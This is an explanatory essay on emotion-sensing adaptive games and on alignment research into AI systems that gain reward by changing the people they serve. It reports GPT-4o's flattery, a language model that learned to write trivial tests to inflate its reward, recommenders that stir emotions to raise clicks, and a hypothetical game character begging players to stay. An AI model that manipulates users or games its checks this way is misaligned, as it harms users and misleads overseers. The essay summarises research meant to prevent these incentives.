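Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favorable numbers. A commercial game studio that judges changes only by comparing how two groups of players behave could make the same mistake.

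### How these systems differ from sensor-driven games

Four differences determine how much a game with a heart-rate sensor has in common with these systems:

| System | What earns a reward | What the software learns from | Length of contact | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider software | Skin conductance near a target | The person in front of it | 280 seconds per session | Six features of a spider |
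| Chang and colleagues' advertising system | Advertisements watched | Earlier players, then the current one | Up to hundreds of levels | Puzzle difficulty |
| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | Choices the researchers selected | A simulated person | One short game | Rewards, symbols or payments |
| Language models trained on ratings | Approval, often among other things | Ratings from many users | One question to months of conversation | Anything it can put into words |

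The spider software was not rewarded for raising skin conductance beyond its target. Playing time, advertising and spending have no such limit, so a system rewarded for them can always gain from another hour of play or another purchase. Approval has a maximum for each answer, but a model can receive more of it as long as the conversation continues. A sensor-driven game would be more like these commercial systems if its designer rewarded it for the highest possible arousal. Changing the objective could remove some of the incentive to keep seeking more.

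The spider software appears to have started from scratch with each person, while the commercial systems learned from thousands or millions of people and applied the results to each new one. A sensor-driven game could do the same. If many players connected their watches to one horror game, the software could learn which events raise heart rate in most people and would then need only a few minutes to adjust to a new player.

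Software has little time to find a person's weaknesses in a session of under five minutes, and the person has little time to come to regret anything. Both become more likely with longer contact, which can also change what people can do without the software. Ascarza and colleagues ask whether players given easier puzzles would play like everyone else once the usual difficulty returned, or whether the help would have kept them from developing the skill. Long contact also gives people time to notice what a system is doing, as many GPT-4o users noticed its flattery, and to leave.

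The most important difference is probably what the software can change. A language model can lie to people, praise them or make them feel guilty for leaving, while a system that controls only puzzle difficulty can only make them win or lose. Lopes and colleagues suggest that adaptive games could use language models to generate dialogue and stories. If such a game measured the player's heart rate and was rewarded for longer sessions, it could have a character beg the player not to log off, and training would reinforce that action if players stayed.

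## Which safeguards were built into these games, and were they tested?

Designers built several safeguards into these games, but almost nobody has compared a game with and without one. The spider system built by Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues had the most. They limited how frightening the spider could become, changed it only in small steps, added an automatic stop and planned for a therapist to choose the target. In their experiment, they kept the first three safeguards on throughout and set the targets themselves, so the results can't show what any of the four contributes. Researchers have tested player control and visible feedback more often, but mostly to see whether players enjoy them.

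Part of the reason is ethical, since nobody should remove an emergency stop to find out who gets hurt. But researchers could test most of these safeguards on simulated players, or in a game where the worst outcome is brief boredom.

### Limits on what the game can change

A range limit fixes in advance which settings the software may use. Each attribute of the spider had two or three possible values, Croissant's arcade game kept the speed multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5, and the live *Pong* game had six ball speeds. The limit doesn't depend on any measurement, so it still holds when a sensor slips or the software's estimate of the player's state is wrong.

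Limiting the settings relies on the designer's judgment of what the worst one will be like. In the spider system, the worst setting was a large, hairy, black spider that jumped very close to the person. The participants, none of whom had arachnophobia, could presumably bear it, but a patient might not. This safeguard also doesn't limit how long someone spends at the worst setting.

The closest thing to a comparison of wide and narrow ranges was accidental. If the printed thresholds for the written rules are correct, the rules had a narrower range than the learning software. Most people found the rule-based sessions less stressful, and the rules also fell further short of the high target. One would expect a narrower range to have both effects, but the two methods also chose their changes differently, so the range may not be the explanation. A proper test would run the same learning software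 with a wide range in some sessions and a narrow one in others.

### One small change at a time

The spider software could change only one attribute, by one step, every 20 seconds. The written rules had the same restriction, so the experiment had no unrestricted version for comparison.

Small steps slow an escalation but don't prevent it. Going from the mildest spider to the most frightening one takes 11 steps, two for each of five attributes and one for hair. At one step every 20 seconds, the game could do this in 220 seconds, and each session lasted 280 seconds.

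The restriction slows the software just as much when it makes the spider less frightening. If the most frightening spider is too much for someone, the software takes another 220 seconds to return to the mildest one, unless the session ends first. A safer rule would let the software make the spider only one step more frightening at a time, but as many steps milder as necessary.

A small change in the settings can also have a large effect on the person. Going from gray to red and going from walking to jumping each count as one step, but someone might barely notice the new color and be badly startled by the jump. To limit the change in fear itself, the software would have to predict how each person will react, which it hasn't yet learned to do when the session begins.

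### Stopping at maximum anxiety

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues designed the system to end the session automatically if someone reached maximum anxiety. They don't report that this ever happened. The highest anxiety level they report is 8 out of 10, although one of their tables implies that one person reached 9. The study therefore provides no evidence that the stop works when someone needs it.

The software's skin conductance scale assumed the same maximum for everyone. If the stop used that scale too, some people could never have triggered it. Someone whose skin conductance rises only a little could be terrified while the software registered moderate anxiety and, with a target of 7, kept making the spider more frightening. A loose electrode could cause the same problem by lowering the reading.

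Participants' own ratings could cover both cases. Participants could see a distress scale throughout and change their rating at any moment, but the software based its changes on skin conductance alone. The researchers could have ended the session whenever a rating passed, say, 90 out of 100, without any new equipment. Some people might be too frightened to move the slider, so it would make sense to keep the sensor-based stop too.

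The participants also had protection that didn't depend on the software. The researchers screened out people with arachnophobia and monitored everyone during the session. They describe the software's own safety measures as "basic" and recommend stronger ones for clinical use:

- **Formal verification:** proving mathematically that the software can't take certain actions.
- **Constrained optimization:** letting the software pursue its target only within a fixed limit, such as a maximum level of distress.
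- **Human-in-the-loop control:** having a person supervise the software's decisions and intervene when necessary.

### A target set by a therapist

In the intended treatment, a therapist chooses the anxiety level and the software finds a spider that produces it. In the study, the experimenters set the target levels instead, at 3 and 7. The study tested how closely the software could approach a given target, but not whether therapists would choose good targets or whether patients would do better as a result. The researchers plan to work with therapists on the design and then run clinical trials.

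Letting the therapist set the target leaves an important decision with someone who knows the patient and is responsible for the treatment, but it gives the therapist less control over how the patient reaches that target. Selecting each spider by hand is slow, but the therapist knows what the patient is about to see. With a target of 7, the patient may see a huge spider, a very close one or one that jumps. A therapist treating someone who panics at sudden movement might want to leave out jumping for the first few sessions, but can't do that by setting a target level.

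The number is also hard to interpret. Because the scale has a fixed maximum, a 7 can mean intense fear in one patient, while another may be unable to reach it. The therapist would have to compare the scale with what each patient reports before relying on it.

A trial could compare sessions in which the therapist only sets the target with sessions in which the therapist also approves each change. If patients improved as much without the approvals and were no more distressed, the extra supervision would probably not be worth the therapist's time.

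### Manual control and override

An override lets the player stop or undo a change the software makes. Researchers have tested the related option of letting players set the difficulty themselves. The *Tetris* players reported slightly more immersion when they controlled the speed, though the difference wasn't significant. The *Pong* players who got every change they asked for didn't enjoy the game significantly more than players whose settings changed at random.

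Those experiments compared full manual control with full automation. None of the experiments described here tested an override, where the software adjusts the game and the player steps in only when it gets something wrong. Researchers could easily test this by giving half the players a button that reverses the last change. Each press would also reveal a mistake that the sensor had missed. If players rarely pressed the button, the researchers would still have to find out why, because players might not have noticed the changes.

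*Nevermind* has a simpler override because players can leave the sensor unplugged and still play the game. They would be under more pressure to accept the sensing if refusing it meant giving up the game.

Overrides are harder to design for therapy, because a patient who can shrink the spider at will may avoid the fear that the treatment is supposed to help them face. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues note that patients might also avoid it by looking away. If looking away calmed them, their skin conductance would fall, and the software would respond by making the spider more frightening. The researchers suggest adding eye tracking, which could help the software distinguish patients who are calm while looking at the spider from those who have looked away.

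### Letting players see and influence the signal

A game can also show players how their bodies affect it, so they can notice when it misreads them and may be able to change the reading.

Kuikkaniemi and colleagues (2010), in *The influence of implicit and explicit biofeedback in first-person shooter games*, tested biofeedback with 36 people before and after explaining to them how it worked. Breathing controlled the adaptation in one condition and skin conductance in the other. Before the explanation, players also completed comparison stages that used simulated signals. The signals affected how fast the character walked and turned, where the weapon pointed, how much it recoiled and how fast it fired.

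According to the summary in *Biofeedback Game Design* (Nacke, Kalyn and colleagues, 2011), players enjoyed the game more once they knew about the biofeedback, and consciously controlling their breathing improved the experience. This is useful evidence because the same people played with the same signals before and after the explanation. But the explained version always came last, so practice may have helped. Being told that the game responded to them may also have made it more enjoyable, as it did in the *Don't Starve* experiments, where the game didn't actually adapt.

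Nacke and colleagues asked which signals players like to use. They built a side-scrolling shooter and separated "direct" signals, which a person can change at will, from "indirect" ones, such as heart rate and skin conductance. Ten people played two versions with sensors and one with only a gamepad, in random order. The sensor versions swapped direct and indirect signals:

| What the signal changed | One sensor version | Other sensor version |
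|---|---|---|
| Size of the target around each enemy | Breathing | Skin conductance |
| Running speed and jump height | Heart rate | Leg muscle |
| Snowfall and speed of the final boss | Temperature, by blowing on a sensor | Heart rate |
| Length of the flamethrower's flame | Skin conductance | Breathing |

Both sensor versions also had an eye tracker, which let players freeze enemies by looking at them.

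Players rated both sensor versions as significantly more fun than the gamepad version, and nine of the ten preferred playing with sensors. But the gamepad version left out the eye-tracking power and the other effects in the table, so players may have enjoyed the extra abilities rather than the sensors. When they could keep only one kind of signal, eight of the ten chose the direct ones. They found the indirect ones slow and hard to control.

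The players' preference for direct signals doesn't show that people like to see or control a reading of their emotions. A direct signal such as flexing a leg is a command, much like pressing a button, and doesn't reveal how the player feels. The researchers also told everyone how to influence each sensor, so no version of the game used hidden sensing.

Players' trouble with skin conductance suggests that visible feedback offers limited protection when the signal is hard to control, because players may only learn that the game's reading of them is wrong. The researchers had suggested laughing, thinking exciting thoughts or biting a lip to raise skin conductance. One player found that lip-biting was one of the few methods that worked, but disliked it once it began to hurt.

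Other players find ways around the sensor. Nacke and colleagues mention *Tokimeki Memorial Oshiete Your Heart*, a 1997 dating game that measured sweating. Some players jogged before playing because the extra sweat made their virtual date go better. This cheating also shows that people who understand a loop can stop it from controlling them.

*Vanish* allows a more direct comparison of visible and hidden adaptation, since players tried both in varying order. Their preferences were almost evenly split, which suggests that hidden adaptation isn't clearly better or worse for players' enjoyment. However, the two versions also changed different parts of the game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the adaptation.

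### Why designers hide the adaptation

Bontchev lists keeping adaptation implicit to players among the principles for building an affective loop. There is good reason to do this, since a monster is less frightening if a message announces that it's coming because the player has calmed down. *Why the Gaming Industry Needs Responsible AI* (2024), an opinion article, adds that players who know about automatic difficulty adjustment may feel less proud of winning, think the game is unfair or exploit the system at other players' expense.

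Players can't object to changes they don't know about. Someone who thinks they finally beat a boss through practice might be annoyed to learn that the game had weakened it. Players who keep losing might blame their own skill, unaware that the game raised the difficulty to hold their attention.

Designers can partly reconcile these aims by disclosing some things and not others. They could tell players before they start that the game reads their heart rate and uses it to make the game more frightening. Players could then decide whether to play without learning when the monster would appear. The exact rule for adapting the game could stay secret until the end of the session, when the game could show how it had interpreted the player's signals and what it had changed.

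This works better for fear than for difficulty. A player who knows that a game gets easier after repeated losses may doubt every later win, even without knowing when the game adjusted. An option to turn the adjustment off would help players who care about earning their wins.

There is also little evidence that disclosure spoils games. The opinion article presents its concerns as possibilities and reports no experiment. In the *Don't Starve* experiments, people who believed the game was adapting to them felt more immersed. But those experiments used a flattering description of an adaptive AI and didn't test whether players felt less proud of their achievements. A stronger test would give everyone the same adaptive game, describe the adaptation accurately to half of them, and measure both immersion and pride in winning.

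The article also proposes risk labels for games. Today's ratings mainly give a suitable age and warn about content such as violence. The new labels would also cover a game's use of AI and personal data, with a short summary for most buyers and details for anyone who wants them. A label could disclose emotion sensing without interrupting play, but it would help only people who read it.

### The ethics of changing how players feel

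Melhart, Togelius and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of AI in Games*, identify different problems in each phase of the affective loop. Provoking emotions can become manipulation. Sensing them threatens privacy, and players usually can't see how the software infers them. When the game adapts, it is often unclear who owns the resulting models and who is responsible for what they do. Their central concern is people's control over their own emotions, which the law protects less well than other personal information.

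Their most worrying example is a company that can estimate when a player is excited or upset, time an offer for that moment, and look for the players most prone to overspending. They also discuss a lawsuit that accused Electronic Arts of using difficulty adjustment to sell loot boxes, which are bundles of random virtual items. The plaintiffs dropped the case, so it is evidence of players' distrust but not of what the company did.

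One could reply that games are meant to move people's emotions. Horror writers and film composers also do this without explaining their methods, and few people feel wronged by it. If it were unethical to change how someone feels without telling them, most entertainment would be unethical.

Melhart and colleagues accept some secrecy, because uncertainty is a basic part of game design and explaining every adjustment can make a game worse. But they accept it only for adjustments that stay within the "magic circle", the separate world of the game in which players agree to be challenged or frightened. They argue that a company using a system's emotional estimates to make money should clearly tell players what the system infers and why.

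This distinction answers much of the objection. Someone who buys a horror game has agreed to be frightened, but not to receive a sales offer when they're least able to resist it. Unlike a film, an adaptive game can also measure a player's pulse and change the next scene in response, so it can exploit weaknesses that a film can't.

The boundary is harder to apply when one change has effects on both sides of it. In the puzzle game with 330,000 players, the company made levels easier, an apparently ordinary adjustment inside the game that also increased spending. A strict reading would require disclosure because the company stood to profit, while a loose reading could count almost any commercial adjustment as part of the game. A clearer test would be what the company rewards the system for, wherever the change takes place.

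Players may want more openness than they get. Melhart and colleagues cite 2004 research showing that users of emotion-sensing systems preferred clear notice and some control over what the sensors reported, though attitudes may have changed since smartwatches became common. Nacke and colleagues found that their ten players were comfortable wearing sensors when they saw a benefit in the game, but these players had volunteered for a study of sensors.

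Melhart and colleagues suggest that emotional models could also protect players by helping to detect signs of addiction, such as relying on a game to change their mood or reacting less and less to it. The company would then have to act on the warning, even if the player was a good customer.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, so a horror game that frightens willing adults would rarely be banned. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2, 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual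 turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on these bans include examples about games. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes one about a system that creates unpredictable, personalized rewards to encourage excessive play. Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* describes another, a game with brain-sensing headgear in which AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal information. The guidelines aren't legally binding, according to a Commission official quoted in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*.

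Article 50 of the Act requires organizations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, a duty originally scheduled to start on August 2, 2026. It covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a heartbeat, so a game that adapts only to scores and purchases would probably not need to give this notice. Games that run only on rules written by people may fall outside the Act altogether, because its recitals exclude such software. The Act also bans inferring emotions in schools except for medical or safety reasons, which could rule out classroom use of the mathematics game that analyzed students' voices.

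Emotion recognition can also count as "high-risk", which brings further duties. Chambers and Partners' *AI in the iGaming Industry*, a legal guide for online gambling companies, gives the example of emotion recognition that leads to adaptive gameplay. These duties were also due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, so the date may have changed.

Players learn from the Article 50 notice that a game is reading their emotions, but they also need to know what the game does with the readings. EU data protection law separately requires companies to say why they process personal data. In 2023, Melhart and colleagues found that many game companies still did not meet that law's privacy requirements.

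## Which objectives would remove the incentive to change the person?

An objective can remove this incentive by giving the software no credit for reward that comes from changing the person. But the software then gets no credit for changes the person asked for, such as losing a fear of spiders. Researchers have proposed several remedies, including penalties, shorter planning and rewards for stated goals, but each has gaps. Some of these remedies have been tested on simulated users, in toy worlds and on language models, but the papers report no test in an emotion-sensing game.

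### When changing the player pays

An invented example shows how the incentive arises. A horror game can follow one of two policies over two sessions, and its reward is the player's rating of each session. Policy A lets the player explore a haunted house, which is what they wanted. Policy B fills the first session with loud, sudden scares. The player likes these less at first, but comes to like them and rates the second session highly.

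| | First session | Second session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Policy B | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Software that maximizes the total chooses B. The second rating is sincere because the player now enjoys the scares, but with their original tastes they would have given that session a 4.

B wins because the game affects the player's tastes, those tastes affect later reward, and the software counts the second session's reward when it chooses what to do in the first. If the player's tastes had stayed the same, B would have earned only 7. If the software had counted only the first session, it would have compared 5 with 3 and chosen A.

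*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test for whether a system has an incentive to change the person. The test uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The system can gain by controlling the player's wants only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through those wants to its reward. In the paper's example, a recommender earns reward from clicks. The posts it shows can change users' opinions, and it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so the recommender could gain by stirring up strong emotions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) calls this kind of behavior "user tampering".

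The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If B's second session earned 6 instead of 9, B would total 9 and lose, but the diagram would have the same arrows.

It also doesn't show which paths are acceptable. In the spider experiment, the system was meant to earn reward by changing people's anxiety. But a slower change, such as recovery over many sessions, could cause trouble. Suppose the software treated a patient over 20 sessions and earned reward whenever the patient's anxiety was at 7. As the patient recovered, fewer of the available spiders could raise their anxiety to 7, so software that planned across all 20 sessions would earn more if the patient stayed afraid. A setpoint limits how much fear the software is rewarded for causing at any moment, but it doesn't remove the incentive to keep the patient afraid. The actual sessions were too short for this problem to arise.

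### Short-sighted software that invests in the future

Making software ignore the future is harder than it sounds. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that software can have an incentive without learning to act on it, and that a change in the training method can lead it to start doing so.

In one test, software repeatedly played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point that round and raised it by one point in the next. Software that counts only immediate reward should not cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

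The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the software often cooperated, although each copy still learned only from immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better in later rounds, so they were more likely to be kept and copied.

This also happened without selection. Q-learning, the method behind the spider software, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it gave future reward no weight. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate just when it was receiving the benefit of having cooperated before, and it credited that benefit to the current move instead of the earlier one.

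A game studio could reproduce the selection effect unintentionally. Suppose it tests ten versions of a game, each optimized only for the current session, and keeps the two with the most players after 30 days. The studio's choice still favors any version that happens to change players in ways that bring them back.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which users became more interested in whatever topic they saw. Selection among 20 recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests, but not in the news simulation.

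### Charging for the change

A penalty leaves the incentive in place and tries to make acting on it unprofitable:

score = total reward − weight × (distance between the player's wants and the wants they would have had anyway)

With a penalty of 3, policy B falls from 12 to 9, and A wins with 10. But if the penalty applies only once, further sessions soon make up for it. The table assumes that every later session earns the same as the second:

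| Sessions | A | B, no penalty | B, single penalty of 3 | B, judged by the original wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 | 21 | 18 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 39 | 36 | 19 |

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, avoid this problem by measuring the change at every step. They ask how much more the content is worth to the changed person than it would have been to the unchanged one:

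distance = sum of (reward under the changed wants − reward under the unchanged wants)

In the two-session example, the distance is 9 − 4 = 5. Subtracting all of it from B's 12 points leaves 7, the same score B gets if we judge both sessions by the original wants.

For training, they used a milder objective that added three scores with equal weight:

objective = reward under current wants + reward under original wants + reward under "natural" wants

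The natural wants are those the person would have developed without the system's influence. If these are the same as the original wants in the example, A scores 30 over two sessions and B scores 26. But each further session adds 15 to A and 17 to B, so B is ahead from the fifth session on, and this objective only weakens the incentive to change the person.

The researchers tested it on 1,000 simulated interactions of ten steps each, in a world they had designed so that shifting users' preferences would pay:

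| Recommender | Engagement | Score under original preferences | Score under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalized recommender was trained to raise the scores in the last two columns, so the large gains there are unsurprising. The drop in engagement of about 30% is more informative, and a company might not accept it.

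These results also relied on knowing exactly how the simulated users' preferences worked. The penalty still helped when the recommender instead trained on a model of users learned from their past choices, which is encouraging because a real company would have only the choices. But the researchers had to assume how preferences lead to choices, and they warn that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

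Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, replace the price with a limit, which extra reward can't outweigh. They compare a person's expected wants under the system with those under a baseline, and set two caps:

sum of the distances over time ≤ B

distance at any one time ≤ δ

B is an influence budget for the whole period. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but the formula caps how far they may be from the baseline, even if they got there slowly. It also compares averages, so if a studio calculated it across all its players, a game that strengthened the taste for fear in half of them and weakened it in the other half might appear to have changed nobody. The paper is theoretical and leaves open how to measure the distance and how large the budget should be.

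### Leaving out reward that comes through the change

Another approach calculates reward as if the system had not affected the person's wants. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences are a good example. Their objective scores an action as follows:

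score = reward from the action, with the delicate part set to what it would have been under a default action

In the two-session example, the default leaves the player's tastes unchanged, so B earns 3 + 4 = 7. Each further session adds 4 to B's total and 5 to A's, so a longer game never makes B worthwhile.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with the new objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent takes the short route.

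This flexibility would be useful in a game. If watching films gave a player a taste for loud scares, the software could provide them, but it would get no credit for creating such a taste.

Everitt and colleagues suggest something similar for the recommender, which would be rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. That model would have to be trained carefully, because data from users already influenced by earlier posts would reintroduce that influence.

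Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that people stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. The objective slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. A horror game could also change players' tastes by accident, by showing them what they like.

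The objective is also hard to calculate. It requires the reward from policy B's second session for a player whom B's first session didn't change, and no such player exists. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't estimate this reward in their general setting. Designers also need to know what causes what, and need either a simulation or further assumptions. An emotion-sensing game would also have to measure what the player wants, which a heart-rate sensor can't do.

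### Planning less far ahead

A short-sighted system chooses the action with the highest immediate reward:

choose the action a that maximizes r(s, a)

Here s is the current situation. In the first session of the example, A earns 5 and B earns 3, so the system chooses A.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't always remove the incentive to change the person. A shorter horizon rules out slow forms of influence and leaves less time for influence to increase the total reward. In one example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points at first, because Bob dislikes the content, and gains 100 from each later exposure. The influence is therefore worthwhile only if the system looks at least three steps ahead.

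But a short horizon can also leave out later harm. Suppose policy B scored 6 in the first session and 2 in the second. A system that counted only the current session would choose B, while one that planned for both would choose A, because A's total is 10 and B's is 8. Clickbait similarly gets a click now but makes people trust the service less later, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

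A very short horizon would also make the software work less well in a game that reads skin conductance. Skin conductance responds slowly, so software that counted only the next 20 seconds could fail to measure much of its own effect.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep some foresight without letting the software learn long-term plans from results. They add an overseer's approval to the immediate reward:

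reward = immediate reward + approval

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later, and it must not depend on what actually happens afterward. In a horror game, a designer might approve of a quiet stretch because it should make the next chase more frightening. If the game based approval on how long the same player stayed afterward, the incentive to change the player could return.

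In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The new method led to lower measured reward but better code.

The method still leaves an incentive to win over the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't prevent sycophancy when each reply earns its own reward. It may also stop a system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of the time because the risks it addresses were still limited.

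### What would have happened anyway?

Both the penalty and the path-specific objective depend on a forecast of how the person would have developed without the system. In the example, we assumed that the player's tastes would have stayed the same. Suppose instead that the player would have come to like loud scares somewhat more anyway, and so would rate B's second session 8 and still rate A's 5. This change in the forecast alone would make B beat A by 11 to 10 under the path-specific objective.

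Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally use the preferences of someone who could see all the available content and freely choose among it. Since nobody can do that, they used a recommender that picks content at random. Random picks make some sense for news, but a horror game with random scares is an odd way to represent life without the game, and it might itself change what players like.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt list other options, such as a trusted default policy, a rule for how preferences usually change, or preferences frozen at their current state. Freezing preferences is the easiest, but it means assuming that ordinary growth would not have happened. A studio could also give some players a fixed version of the game and see how their tastes develop. That would show the average effect of adaptation, but not how any one player would have changed.

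The natural course can also be bad. If a player's gaming is already becoming compulsive and would get worse without help, a system that stays close to the natural course will let it get worse. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this problem for addiction, discrimination and violence, where protecting someone's freedom to choose may require intervention. They also suggest the baseline should depend on the setting. For educational software, it could be a human tutor, who is supposed to change the student. By the same reasoning, the baseline for the spider software could be a good therapist.

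### When the person wants to change

The numbers from the two-session example also fit a player who is afraid of spiders and wants to lose that fear. Policy A shows pleasant scenes without spiders and earns 5 in each session. Policy B starts with an unpleasant exposure session that earns 3. The player becomes less afraid and rates the second session 9, but would have rated it 4 with their original fear.

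B is now the policy we want, but the penalty, the path-specific objective and the short horizon all still lead to A, because the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point in their 2024 paper. The same mathematics can describe either objectionable or welcome influence, so we can't always tell from the formulas which we have.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and finds that each can either encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be useful. An objective that judges everything by what a person initially wants can keep them stuck with those wants. For example, a therapy chatbot with this objective may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that a person endorses at the start, even if they would later have questioned them.

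Judging everything by the person's final wants can instead strengthen the incentive to change the person. In the horror version of the example, the changed player might look back and rate the first session's scares 9 as well, which would bring B's score to 18.

Kanwal and Tran's requirement that people endorse the result afterward has the same weakness, since the system may have changed them into people who would endorse it. Combining this requirement with their cap on influence helps, but a tight cap could also block the therapy.

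The most cautious of the eight objectives allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would rule out the manipulative horror game if one possible version of the player preferred no game. It could also rule out exposure therapy, because a panicking patient may wish the session had never started. Doing nothing always passes the test, and in some of the paper's examples it is the only policy that passes.

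Someone therefore has to decide which changes are legitimate before any of these formulas can help, and the obvious choice is to ask the person the system would change.

### Can someone steer a stated goal?

A system could earn reward for progress toward a goal that the person states before it starts:

reward = progress toward the goal stated at the start

With this objective, the spider software could earn reward when patients manage to stay in a room with a real spider, instead of when their skin conductance reaches 7. Their recovery would then increase its reward. If the player had asked for a slow, unsettling story, the horror game would earn no extra reward for giving them a taste for loud scares.

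A person can sincerely want a goal and still dislike the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. Software that held him to his original goal would keep him writing. People also need to be able to change their minds. In another example, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then asks it for fast food. Software has no formula for telling whether a change like this is considered or a moment of weakness.

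Asking people again lets them update their goals, but it also gives the system a chance to influence their answers. If a game has already made a player like loud scares, the player may sincerely ask for more.

The wording of a question can also affect the preferences people express. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether changing the question could bring people's expressed preferences closer to a model the researchers had chosen. The purpose was benign, since answers that fit the model make it easier to learn what people want. One rewording led to better learned reward functions, while another gave mixed results. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favor a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the odds are the same.

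The arrow test from Everitt and colleagues also applies here. If the software can affect the player's stated goal, and that goal determines its reward, the software may earn more reward by steering the player toward a goal that is easy to meet. To remove that influence, a studio could ask players for their goal before the first session, in wording the software can't change, and let them revise their answer in a menu outside the game. If a character in the game asked just after a thrilling chase, the software could influence the answer through its choice of scene.
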